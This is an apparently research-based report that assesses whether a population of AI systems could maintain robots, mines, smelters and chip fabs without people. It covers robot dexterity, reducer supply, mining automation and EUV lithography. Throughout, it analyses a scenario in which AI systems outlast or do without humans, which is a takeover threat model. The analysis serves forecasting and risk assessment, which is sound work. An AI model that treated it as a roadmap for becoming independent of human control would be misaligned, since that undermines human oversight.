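Taking a bulb out doesn't take much precision, eesel AI explains, but putting one in requires keeping it aligned while turning it. Some of these rates are probably higher now, because version 2.5 raised success rates by 30 to 100%, depending on the task.

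The tests closest to repairing a server involve cables. One robot plugged in four kinds of rigid connector without a failure, taking 27 seconds for each. CATL, a Chinese battery maker, uses humanoid robots to plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed, with 99% reliability. But when Rivière and Denain looked in February, no robot had tried to connect the cables inside a desktop computer's case, where space is tight and the sockets are hard to see, and no robot could assemble flat-pack furniture. In the nearest attempt at furniture, a robot held planks in place while a person drove all the screws.

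Rivière and Denain consider the main bottleneck to be transfer, the ability to handle new objects and places without much retraining. Robots can now at least transfer skills between bodies. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that a version of the model that runs on the robot can learn to control a new two-armed body within a few hours, usually from fewer than 200 examples. An AI population assembling robots from mismatched parts would need a similar ability.

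### Control or hardware?

In their debate, Cotra and Lee disagree about why humanoids aren't more useful. Cotra thinks control software holds them back more than their bodies do, as she believes it did with self-driving cars. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, makes a similar argument in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He points out that people began using remote manipulators to handle radioactive material in the late 1940s, and later used them to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. He argues that if a machine can do skilled work when a person controls it, it could do the same work when an AI controls it equally well.

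Binder also argues that good hands matter less than people think. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. The wearer can still feel some of the load through the arm and the cable, which slightly weakens the example, but it suggests that a patient and intelligent user can do a lot with a simple gripper.

Lee thinks the hardware is further behind. The human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to hold something without crushing it. According to Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, the roboticist Rodney Brooks goes further and argues that engineers don't yet have sensors that could record what a human hand feels, so they can't collect the data to train a robot to use touch. Collier also mentions the reply that robots can make up for this with other sensors, just as self-driving cars have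 lidar and radar as well as cameras. Figure's newest humanoid has cameras in its palms and touch sensors in its fingertips, and the company's *Introducing Helix 02* describes how the robot's control software uses both.

Lee's other objection is that robots are less durable than people. A prototype might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut. If each robot works for two hours and then charges for one, three robots can keep two working at all times. Repairs are a harder problem than battery life, and companies publish little about them. Sacra's *Figure AI* reports that the main reliability lessons from BMW's plant concerned the electronics in the robot's forearm and wrist, which Figure redesigned for its next model.

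Recent results suggest that control software is the main limit on what robots can do today. In Figure's home trials, the robots completed 56% of trials with software that had learned from a large collection of data on human behaviour before it trained on the three tasks. An otherwise comparable version without that earlier training completed only 9%. Apollo 2's results also improved greatly between July and November with new software. It is unclear from these gains whether better software would bring today's hands to a 99.9% success rate, or whether progress would stop earlier because the robot can't feel what it is doing.

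A fairly cheap experiment could help settle whether the robots' hardware or software causes their failures. Skilled people would remotely control the robots on tasks the robots now fail, using only the robots' own cameras and sensors. If the people could tie the rubbish bag 95% of the time, the hands would be good enough and the software would be at fault. If they failed as often as the AI did, the hands or sensors would be the more likely cause, though clumsy controls could also explain it.

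Measuring durability requires different evidence, namely records of how often hundreds of robots broke over thousands of hours and what each repair cost. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks of round-the-clock work. By the same arithmetic, a week of its work is worth about $5,000. A robot that broke down every week, as in Lee's example of the worn elbow motor, would still make money if each repair cost $500, but not if it cost $5,000.

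Without people, repairs mostly use up the robots' own time. Suppose each robot works for a full week (168 hours) before it breaks down. If another robot can fix it in 8 hours, repairs take up about 5% of the robots' working time. If it takes 80 hours, they take up almost half, and at 168 hours the robots can do nothing but repair each other. So even robots that break down often could sustain themselves if they were quick to fix and had enough spare parts.

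Cotra would like to see a graph of how robot hands are improving, and to know whether $100 million would be enough to build a great hand. Lee would watch the number of humanoid robots, their cost and how easy they are to repair. He accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs, perhaps after people redesigned machines with bigger knobs.

### Humanoids and specialised machines

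Most robots are not humanoid. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted five million industrial robots in use in 2025, and the large majority of them follow a script or a remote operator's commands. A fixed arm is faster than a humanoid at a job that never changes, and usually cheaper to maintain. Carmakers want humanoids because they built most of their plants for people, and rebuilding a plant around conventional robots often costs more than the robots. Small factories that keep changing products want them for a similar reason.

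Lee expects most automation to remain specialised, with a simple robot doing 90% of a task and a person doing the rest, such as setting down the box of parts so that the robot doesn't have to walk. Lee expects the robot's share to rise to between 95 and 99%, and companies to expand by hiring people for the remainder. Warehouses already divide work this way. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, but an employee has to bring it to the right place. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks items off shelves at close to human speed and calls a person when it can't handle one.

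This arrangement suits the company, which has saved nearly all the labour and has little to gain from automating the rest. But if an AI population had no people to help it, a single step that no machine could do would stop production. Lee therefore treats humanoids as the key indicator. If robotics advanced rapidly but factories made few humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role. Cotra would count any machine that took over more of the work, humanoid or not.

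Binder expects factories to change so that less of the work needs hands. For example, a drill can be built into a robot's arm, so the robot doesn't need a hand to hold it. That would leave fewer odd jobs, and a few humanoids might be enough to do them, since speed matters little in a job that comes up once a week. But these jobs would also be the most varied, and humanoids are worst at varied work.

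### How many robots factories make

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), another study for Epoch AI, gives the most detailed estimates of robot production. The doubling times below are based on output from 2022 to 2025.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
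| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

If these trends continued to 2031, the world would be making about 75 million humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière don't trust that figure, because growth from such a small base is easy and most buyers today want humanoids for research or marketing. But the trend hasn't slowed yet. City News Service expects Chinese shipments to rise from about 18,000 in 2025 to 62,500 in 2026, which would be a doubling roughly every seven months. Quadrupeds are a more reliable guide, since customers already use them for inspection and security.

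Demand for robots could grow much faster if they became able to do most manual work. To see how industry might respond, Denain and Rivière looked at six cases in which war suddenly raised demand for a product. The figures are the factors by which output multiplied each year.

| Product | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
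| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 |
| First-person-view (FPV) drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 |

In the cases they consider most comparable, the yearly growth multiplier became 1.4 to 2.2 times larger. Output of quadruped robots now grows about 2.3-fold a year. Applying the same increase would raise that growth to between 3.2-fold and 5-fold a year, so output would double roughly every five to seven months. For arms, wheeled robots and drones, they estimate a doubling time of 10 to 16 months.

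Robot production could grow more slowly or more quickly than the wartime comparison suggests. Governments at war can order car factories to make tanks, and robot companies have no such power. On the other hand, the market for machines that replace manual workers would be far larger than the market for artillery shells. Even with government money and wartime urgency, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

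New factories also take time to build. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if money is not a constraint. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, though converting an existing car plant can take as little as six to ten months. The United States has moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots, according to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, and this may widen the gap between China and the West.

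Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take around 40,000 workers, and running them would take between 40,000 and 120,000. The floor area estimate is optimistic because it assumes that RoboFab, the American company Agility's factory, will reach 60% of its target of 10,000 humanoids a year. RoboFab now makes between 150 and 500 a year.

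### Why gears set the limit

An electric motor small enough to fit in a robot's knee spins fast but turns with little force. A reducer, a compact set of gears between the motor and the joint, trades speed for force. With a 100-to-1 reducer, a motor spinning 3,000 times a minute turns the joint 30 times a minute, with nearly 100 times the motor's turning force.

The gears have to fit very closely. If a shoulder reducer has a tenth of a degree of slack, a hand 70 centimetres away can move by more than a millimetre, and slack in the elbow and wrist adds to the error. The hand could then miss a small socket. Manufacturers therefore work to tolerances of micrometres, and relatively few factories can make such precise gears in large numbers.

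Denain and Rivière base their limit on the supply of three kinds of reducer for a fairly simple humanoid. Each robot needs six planetary reducers, in joints such as the thighs that carry heavy loads, and the world makes about 3 million a year, enough for 500,000 robots. Each also needs four cycloidal reducers, common in elbows, and the 2 million made each year are enough for the same number of robots. Strain wave reducers, which are small enough for wrists and fingers, would run out later. Each robot needs 12, and the world makes about 12 million a year, enough for a million robots.

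The same calculation for other parts gives higher limits. Each figure assumes that robot makers get the entire world supply.

| Part | Humanoids a year | Quadrupeds a year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 750,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | – |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 1.5 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 2.5 million |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure joint angles | 1.25 million | 2.5 million |
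| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | – |
| Lead screws and ball screws (each) | 2.5 million | – |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 7.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 10 million |

Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring would run out only at far higher production. In practice, the limit on reducers is lower than 500,000, because industrial robots and other machines also need them.

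The number of robots that can be made each year also depends on whether they need complex hands. Tesla's current Optimus humanoid has about 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand, and Denain and Rivière estimate that hands like these could at least triple the number of reducers per robot. If the need for every type of reducer tripled, the limit would fall to about 167,000 robots a year. Finger reducers are also much smaller than the others, so existing factories might struggle to make them. If Binder is right that simple grippers are good enough, this problem mostly goes away. Using wheels instead of legs would also help, by removing the hip, knee and ankle joints.

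The other way to raise the limit is to make more reducers. This is much easier than making more chips, because it needs no clean rooms and Chinese manufacturers are already investing heavily. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, which would allow 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. They think that after a surge in demand, output could grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million a year.

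Combining all of this, they think that if the surge came at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Their estimate from the wartime comparison alone was 10 to 30 million. For quadrupeds, their central estimate is 8 to 15 million.

Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, gives a far higher estimate, that converted car factories could produce about a billion robots a year within five years. The world's car plants make 135 billion kilograms of cars a year, and half of that capacity, by weight, would make about 840 million 80-kilogram robots. But weight is a poor guide to how many robots the plants could make, as it was for the lunar factory. A billion humanoids with 22 reducers each would need 22 billion reducers, about 1,300 times what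 the world now makes. One reader of Todd's post objected similarly that robots need precision parts and careful calibration that cars don't, and guessed that scaling up would take 20 years. Todd had already argued in the post that advanced AI could speed up the work, but a car plant would still need very different machinery to make reducers.

### Magnets and machine tools

The motors in a robot's joints usually contain strong permanent magnets made from iron, boron and neodymium, a rare-earth metal. China makes most of the world's supply of these magnets. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for some rare-earth magnets, and Elon Musk said this had affected production of Optimus. Without people, AI systems would face no export controls, but they would have to mine and refine the metals themselves.

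The supply of machine tools may be slower to expand. Gears, bearings and screws need grinding to their final shape, and Binder notes that the machine tools needed to build more robots are in short supply. If one grinding machine takes 20 minutes to finish the gears for a reducer and runs day and night, it can handle about 26,000 reducers a year. Making 10 million humanoids a year with 22 reducers each would take more than 8,000 such machines. That is manageable, but grinding machines need precision parts too, so the first wave of expansion would have to split existing machine tools between making robot parts and making more machine tools.

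### Which steps robots already do

Robots and other automatic machines already do much of the work of making robots. Computer-controlled machine tools cut the metal parts, and other machines place and solder the chips on circuit boards. At ZhaoFeng, Kuavo humanoids load parts in a factory that makes bearings, though for cars rather than robots. At CATL, humanoids connect battery packs, and robotic arms help build other robots.

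People mostly do the jobs in between. They set up and repair the machine tools, thread cables through the robot's limbs, assemble the joints and calibrate the finished robot. City News Service's report forecasts that it will be at least eight years before humanoids assemble wiring, weld, paint or polish in car factories. Fixed arms already do much of the welding and painting, so wiring is the more serious gap. Eight years seems too long, because success rates rose quickly in 2026 and humanoids at CATL can already plug in flexible cables.

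Making humanoids still takes human work. Agility expects RoboFab to employ 500 people when it makes 10,000 humanoids a year, or one worker for every 20 robots made annually, not counting workers at its suppliers. If capable humanoids took over those jobs, they could also help build the next factories. Denain and Rivière leave this robot labor out of their forecast because it would matter only once many capable robots were at work, but they expect it to speed up production after the first few waves.

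## Mining and refining the raw materials

Making more robots and chips takes more metal. Driverless trucks now haul nearly all the ore at some large mines, but no large mine runs without people, who still operate most shovels, handle explosives and repair almost everything. Running out of ore is a smaller problem, because aluminium can replace much of the copper that industry uses, and machines could reuse metal that people have already mined.

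Copper is a good example because nearly all motors, transformers and computers contain it. Miners now dig ore that averages about 0.5% copper, so producing a tonne of the metal takes at least 200 tonnes of ore. A mill turns that ore into a little over 3 tonnes of a powder called concentrate, which is about 30% copper. A smelter and a refinery then turn the concentrate into almost pure metal.

### Finding, drilling and blasting

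Geologists find new deposits by mapping rocks, testing soil and measuring magnetism, then drilling to see what lies underneath. Software can interpret much of the data, but crews still move the drill rigs and collect the samples. Resolute Mining, which mines gold in West Africa, plans 5,000 metres of drilling just to learn how far two known deposits in Côte d'Ivoire extend, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). An AI population could put off exploration for a long time, since known copper reserves would last about 40 years at today's rate of mining.

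Miners break up rock by drilling rows of holes and detonating explosives in them. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Surface Blasthole Drills in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counts 426 surface-mine drills that run autonomously or are equipped to. Australia has 166 and Chile has 58. People usually load the explosives and connect the detonators. Wireless detonators remove the need for wiring, but a person or machine still has to load each hole.

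### Driverless trucks

Hauling is the most automated step, because trucks repeat the same trips on private roads. In July 2026, GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counted 5,684 haul trucks that drove themselves or were equipped to. A year earlier, the total was 3,832, according to GlobeNewswire's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector 2025 Industry Research* (2025). China accounted for about 95% of the increase and now has 3,843. Mining Technology reports that Australia had 1,024 in July 2025.

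*Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites* (Robarts, 2025) reports that only 4.2% of trucks, loaders and surface drills are autonomous, ready for autonomy or remotely controlled, up from less than 1% in 2020.

At Freeport's Bagdad copper mine in Arizona, 33 trucks have driven themselves since August 2025, and the company planned to park the last seven staffed trucks at the end of that year. People still operate the shovels that load the driverless trucks. Freeport's *Bagdad Autonomous Haulage Fleet Conversion Fully Implemented* (2025) reports that 217 drivers moved to other roles, including about 80 who now run shovels and other equipment and 15 who support the driverless system. Freeport had promised that no driver would lose a job, so these moves don't show how many workers the mine needed.

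The conversion took about two and a half years. Freeport built a command centre, widened roads, upgraded the communications network and set aside a zone for the trucks. It also dug two tunnels so that staff vehicles could avoid the zone, according to Freeport's *Infrastructure Improvements Nearing Completion for Bagdad Autonomous Project* (2025). Some of this construction protected people, so a mine with nobody in it wouldn't need it. But after the trucks had moved 50 million tons, a manager quoted in Freeport's *Bagdad Autonomous Haulage Passes 50-million-Ton Mark* (2026) called pit technicians, builders and controllers critical to keeping the system running.

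At Yimin, an open-pit coal mine in Inner Mongolia, 100 electric trucks have no driver's cab. Huawei, which supplied the network, reports in *World's First Fleet of 100 5G-A Autonomous Electric Mining Trucks* that each truck carries 90 tonnes and can work at −40°C. Mining Technology reports that the mine used to need about 300 trucks and 1,200 drivers. The mine plans to add 200 more driverless trucks over about three years.

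Automatic stations at Yimin change a truck's battery in about five minutes, with a success rate above 98%. If 100 trucks each changed batteries five times a day, up to 10 of the 500 changes could fail. Technicians nearby could easily deal with these failures, but without them the stations would have to clear every failure automatically, or trucks would soon be stuck.

*Automation and Water-Saving Technologies*, a set of case studies by IGF, an intergovernmental forum on mining, describes staffing in the Pilbara, Western Australia's iron-ore region, in about 2019. A driverless truck system there needed at least two people in the control room and two in the field on each shift. That is far fewer people than one driver per truck would require, but the count excludes mechanics and everyone else at the mine. The region's three iron-ore companies still employed about 25,000 people.

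Field staff sometimes have to recover driverless trucks that have stopped. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2025) describes a 2021 incident in which a communications trailer failed and two driverless trucks stopped, as they should when they lose contact. The mine sent two operators to recover them manually, but the trucks unexpectedly drove forward as the operators tried to climb aboard.

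### An underground mine built for automation

Resolute's Syama gold mine in Mali has one of the most ambitious automated systems underground. The company designed the underground section, which opened in December 2018, for machines that drill, load and haul by themselves. Resolute's chief executive at the time said in Freight News' *Autonomous mining operation quantifies productivity gains* that ore would reach the surface without anyone handling it manually.

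Machines did much of the work at the Syama mine, but not all. Mining Magazine's *Syama's automation surge* reports that the software for filling the loaders' buckets was about 70% effective in early 2020, up from 40% at first. An operator could load by remote control instead. Automatic drilling did better, increasing the metres drilled by 21% and accuracy by 20%. Some machines could work 22 hours a day instead of 15, partly because they didn't have to wait for fumes to clear after a blast.

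IGF points out that "a fully automated mine is not people-free". Staff at Syama monitor, service and repair the machines. The underground mine and the older open pit together provided 1,500 jobs.

Syama has also had trouble with supplies. Resolute Mining reports that a shortage of explosives in 2025 cut the ore from the underground mine by about 200,000 tonnes. The following spring, fighting and unsafe roads delayed deliveries of explosives and mining equipment. Resolute Mining's *Syama Operational Update* (2026) forecast about 30,000 ounces of gold for the second quarter, down from the 40,000 to 45,000 planned. The company's remedies included hiring more operators.

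Without people, there would be no fighting, but the firms that make the explosives would also have no workers. Resolute planned to build a plant at the mine to make its own explosives. That would shorten the supply line, but the plant would still need a chemical factory to supply ammonium nitrate, which makes up most of such explosives.

### From ore to metal

Crushers and rotating mills grind the ore to powder. Then, in flotation, air bubbles carry the copper minerals to the top of a tank of water, where they collect as froth. Control software can adjust the flow of ore, water and chemicals while a few people watch from a control room. Crews do the physical work when parts wear out. Rock gradually erodes the steel lining of a mill, for example, and they have to stop the mill and replace heavy plates inside it.

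A smelter melts the concentrate and burns off its sulphur. The refinery then hangs plates of this copper in an acid bath, where an electric current moves the metal onto new plates and leaves most impurities behind. Automatic cranes can lift the plates, but the smelter's furnaces need regular rebuilding. Reuters' *Zambia's copper smelters plan extended shutdowns, squeezing output and chemical supplies* says smelters there normally close for 30 days of maintenance a year. In 2026, one overdue smelter planned to close for 40 to 45 days, and another for about two months. This maintenance would be hard for robots because it involves many heavy jobs that come up only once a year.

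A fault in one part of a smelter can stop the rest. Luk and Nguyen (2024) report in *Daye copper plant in China to close for 3 months after fire* that a fire in the unit that makes sulphuric acid stopped smelting at a large Chinese plant. The company had aimed to produce 870,000 tonnes of copper that year but cut its forecast to 680,000. The acid unit matters because it captures the furnace's poisonous sulphur gas. Machines that didn't need clean air could let the gas escape, but would lose the acid, which other copper plants need.

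### When the acid runs out

Those plants instead use leaching, in which acid dissolves copper out of the ore and an electric current recovers it. Leaching produces about a fifth of Chile's copper. The country imported roughly half of its acid in 2025, according to finanzen.at's *Chile copper output nears 23-year low as mines struggle* (2026). China, its largest supplier, restricted exports in May 2026. Diario Financiero's *Precios del ácido sulfúrico se disparan en Chile y presionan producción cuprífera* cites an estimate that Chinese acid supports the production of about 200,000 tonnes of Chilean copper a year.

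Zambia also ran short of sulphuric acid in 2026. Shanghai Metals Market's *Sulphuric Acid Shortage Emerges as a Constraint on Zambia’s Copper Growth* (2026) reports that some metal processors closed temporarily and that output at one small refinery fell by 31% in a quarter, though maintenance and other problems contributed. The large Kansanshi mine was less exposed to the shortage because its own smelter made about 1.1 million tonnes of acid in 2025, nearly all of which the mine used. An AI population would have good reason to copy that arrangement, since a site that makes its own acid doesn't have to wait for deliveries of it, although the acid plant would also need repairs.

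### Poorer ore

Miners usually dig the richest and most accessible ore first. In 1900, copper ore averaged about 2% metal, four times today's grade. As the grade falls, trucks and mills must handle more rock for each tonne of copper, which takes more machines and energy. Leaching also takes more acid. According to figures in La Tercera's *Experto en cobre*, Chile's leaching plants used about 3.3 tonnes of acid per tonne of copper in 2009 and 7.3 in 2025.

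Chile has to keep opening or expanding mines just to maintain its output. Mines opened or expanded since 2003 produced about 1.33 million tonnes in 2025, yet finanzen.at expects the country's total output in 2026 to be only slightly above its 2003 level. Breakdowns and bad weather also reduced output this year.

Binder estimates what would happen if the world economy became much larger. He assumes that the equipment needed for mining and milling rises in proportion to the rock processed. Smelting costs stay about the same, because the concentrate going into the furnace is no poorer. In the table, today's grade is an average, and the others are for the poorest ore miners would have to use. The amounts of ore do not account for any loss of copper.

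| Size of economy | Copper in the ore | Ore per tonne of copper | Mining equipment per tonne, relative to today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 200 tonnes | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.37% | 270 tonnes | 1.4 |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 400 tonnes | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 670 tonnes | 3.3 |

The last row is the least reliable. Ordinary mills work poorly on ore with less than about 0.2% copper, and near 0.1% the ore reaches what geologists call the mineralogical barrier. Above the barrier, copper forms separate mineral grains that a mill can free by grinding. Below it, single copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them means breaking down the rock chemically, which could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Iron and aluminium are so common that they have no such barrier.

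Aluminium is also the main substitute for copper. It conducts 61% as well for the same thickness, so an aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one, but it weighs only half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors and transformers wound with it are about 1.3 times larger, which matters little in a substation but could be a problem in a robot's wrist. Smelting aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne, so the substitution partly trades a shortage of copper ore for a need for more power. Binder finds that even without this substitution, higher mining costs would slow the growth of the whole economy only slightly.

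AI systems that outlasted people could also recycle the metal people left behind. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper, equal to about 35 years of mining at today's rate, and nearly all of it is still in use in buildings, cables and machines. Robots would still have to strip out and melt this copper, but recycling it could let them put off some of the hardest mining for decades.

### Materials that are harder to replace

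Industry needs some other materials in much smaller amounts but gets most of them from one or two places.

| Material | Main uses | Main source | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-purity quartz | Crucibles for melting silicon | Spruce Pine, North Carolina | Synthetic quartz, at higher cost |
| Gallium | Power electronics, radio chips | China | Silicon in many devices, with lower performance |
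| Germanium | Optical fibre, infrared lenses | China | Other materials for some uses |
| Neodymium and dysprosium | Strong magnets for motors | China, with some dysprosium from Myanmar | Weaker magnets, or motors without them |
| Natural graphite | Batteries | China | Synthetic graphite |
| Cobalt | Some batteries | Democratic Republic of Congo | Iron-phosphate batteries |

China produces 99% of the world's newly refined gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). China's ban on selling gallium and germanium to the United States is on hold until January 27, 2027. Exporters still need licences, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

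Many countries refine aluminium ore, and gallium is a by-product, so China's share reflects cost more than geology. But new suppliers take time to develop. When China first suspended the ban in November 2025, the Tom's Hardware article *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* reported that none of the Western projects to replace its supplies would reach a large scale within a year. A stockpile would help more with gallium than with copper, because the world uses only hundreds of tonnes of gallium a year.

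Dysprosium is harder to get in quantity. It makes up 2 to 4% of magnets that have to work at high temperatures, and it occurs mixed with other rare earths. Binder estimates that getting enough of it could require processing 50 to 100 times its weight in rare earths and storing or discarding the rest. Ferrite magnets need no rare earths, but they store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy, so motors that use them are heavier, which matters less in a pump than in a robot's arm.

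### Repairs at every site

Lee expects people to keep doing the small part of each job that robots can't. For a job at a mine in Chile, he argues, someone would have to be at the mine. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these leftover tasks, as language models took over many kinds of writing at once. But every remote site would need those robots, spare parts, and a way to repair the robots.

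Small gaps in the AI systems' abilities would add up. Suppose they depend on 30 mines, mills and chemical plants, and each has a 1% chance every week of a fault that only a person can fix. With people available, these faults would cause a short stoppage at one of the sites every three or four weeks. Without people, each fault would close a site permanently, and about 12 of the 30 would have closed after a year. If one of the 12 were the only source of acid or explosives, the sites that depended on it would stop once their stocks ran out.

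The number of driverless trucks is a poor measure of how close mining is to running without people. Better measures would be how long a mine can operate before someone has to visit it, and how many of the visits are for repairs. A stronger test would be to run a mine, its mill and a smelter for a full year, including the annual maintenance shutdown, with robots doing all the work on site. The operators would also have to list everything delivered from outside, including explosives and furnace bricks, because people might still be making those supplies.

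## Making the computer chips

A server's processors are harder to replace than its metals. They are made in chip factories called fabs, where silicon wafers already move between machines without anyone touching them. But people still maintain and repair the machines. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns, and it makes about 65 a year. AI systems that only had to replace their worn-out chips would need very few of these machines, but they would still need nearly all the industries that supply them.

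### From quartz to a finished processor

Furnaces turn quartz into crude silicon. Chemical plants convert the silicon into a gas, purify it, and turn it back into a solid with no more than about one foreign atom in a billion. A machine then melts this silicon in a crucible and slowly pulls out a single large crystal. Saws slice the crystal into wafers, which are discs 30 centimetres across.

A fab builds circuits on each wafer one layer at a time. A machine coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes when light hits it. A lithography machine projects the layer's pattern onto the coating, and a developer washes away part of the coating. Other machines then etch the exposed material, or shoot in atoms such as boron or phosphorus to change how well it conducts. Others deposit films of metal or insulator a few atoms thick, and others polish the surface flat for the next layer. A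 leading-edge chip takes thousands of steps and has as many as 100 layers, according to Arena Magazine's *Teaching Sand to Think*.

With so many steps, each one has to be almost perfect. If a chip goes through 2,000 steps and each has a 0.1% chance of ruining it, only about 14% of the chips will work. If the chance is 0.01%, about 82% will.

Machines test the wafer, cut it up and package the working chips. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips made in separate fabs. Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory on a shared base so that data can pass between them quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that the processor leaves the fab about 16 weeks before the finished product ships and is packaged about 8 weeks before shipping.

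A leading-edge chip factory costs roughly $10 billion to $25 billion. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) gives a typical construction time of three to five years, though some people in the industry estimate two to four.

### Who works in a fab

Inside a modern fab, vehicles hanging from ceiling rails carry sealed boxes of wafers between machines, and software routes each box. This also keeps people away from the wafers, which helps because skin and clothing shed particles that ruin chips. An engineer who develops AI models for one of Samsung's American fabs says leading-edge production is fully automated except for maintaining and repairing the equipment.

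Maintaining and repairing a fab's machines takes many people. *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026) reports that technicians and similar workers hold nearly half of the jobs at American foundries, the fabs that make chips for other companies. Technicians install, calibrate and repair the machines. Scientists and engineers, who develop the manufacturing steps and find out why they fail, make up 39% of the country's fabrication workforce. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, expected its first three fabs in Arizona to employ about 6,000 people. Press reports in late 2023 said that Samsung hoped to run fabs without people by 2030, but its fabs still have technicians.

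Robots would have to be very reliable to take over this work. The Samsung engineer says a robot that confused two similar seals and fitted the wrong one could cause enormous losses. Humanoids that load car parts still fail once or twice in every hundred attempts, and a technician's work is much more varied.

Fabs also depend on the companies that made their machines for repair crews and parts, and would start to lose machines without them. In the second quarter of 2026, ASML earned €2.8 billion, about 30% of its sales, from servicing and upgrading machines already in use (ASML, 2026).

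### The EUV machine

The finest layers of an advanced chip need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a much shorter wavelength than visible light, so it can print smaller features. According to ASML's *Our business strategy*, the machine makes this light by firing a laser at tiny droplets of tin in a near vacuum. The laser turns each droplet into plasma 40 times hotter than the surface of the Sun, and the plasma gives off a burst of EUV light. The latest machines do this 60,000 times a second.

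Almost every material absorbs EUV light, including glass, so the machine has to use mirrors instead of lenses. According to Winston, who writes the newsletter Frontier, each mirror has up to 100 alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick. Each layer reflects very little light, but the combined reflections form a usable beam. The mirrors direct the light onto a mask, which carries the pattern, and then onto the wafer. The mask and wafer move in opposite directions during the exposure, and the machine has to keep them aligned to less than a nanometre.

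ASML has 5,100 suppliers. LightSource's *5,100 Suppliers vs. One Country* lists the companies that supply the main parts.

| Part | Job | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Drive laser | Vaporises the tin | TRUMPF, Germany |
| Light source | Produces the EUV light | Cymer, an American company that ASML bought in 2013 |
| Mirrors | Direct and focus the light | Zeiss, Germany |
| Stages | Move the mask and wafer | ASML and specialist suppliers |
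| Vacuum vessels and other modules | Hold and connect the rest | VDL and other Dutch companies |

ASML assembles each EUV machine from about 100,000 parts in Veldhoven, tests it, takes it apart, ships it and rebuilds it in the customer's fab. The Samsung engineer estimates that assembly takes four to five months, or seven to nine including set-up in the fab. ASML sold 17 EUV machines for €4.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

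ASML can make around 65 of its standard EUV machines in 2026. It plans to raise that capacity by 30% for 2027, to about 85, and is looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring it to about 110. It still expects demand to exceed supply in both years. The machines are also getting faster. Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* records that the model ASML mostly sold in 2025 processes 220 wafers an hour, up from 160 for the previous model.

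Money alone can't speed this up much in the short run, because some parts have only one supplier. ASML can't make more machines than Zeiss can supply mirrors for. ASML has been funding Zeiss's expansion, and by the end of 2025 it had lent Zeiss €1.9 billion, according to longform.social.

### How much AGI would speed up chip production

The world's capacity to make chips now grows by about 7% a year. The Samsung engineer thinks that AI able to do all desk work at ten times human speed would raise this only to between 8.4 and 9.1% over the next two to three years, even with capable humanoid robots. For the most advanced chips, growth would rise from 14% to between 16.8 and 18.2%. After three years of growth at 9.1%, the world would have only 6% more capacity than after three years at 7%. The engineer is fairly confident about what limits growth, but says the growth rates themselves are a guess.

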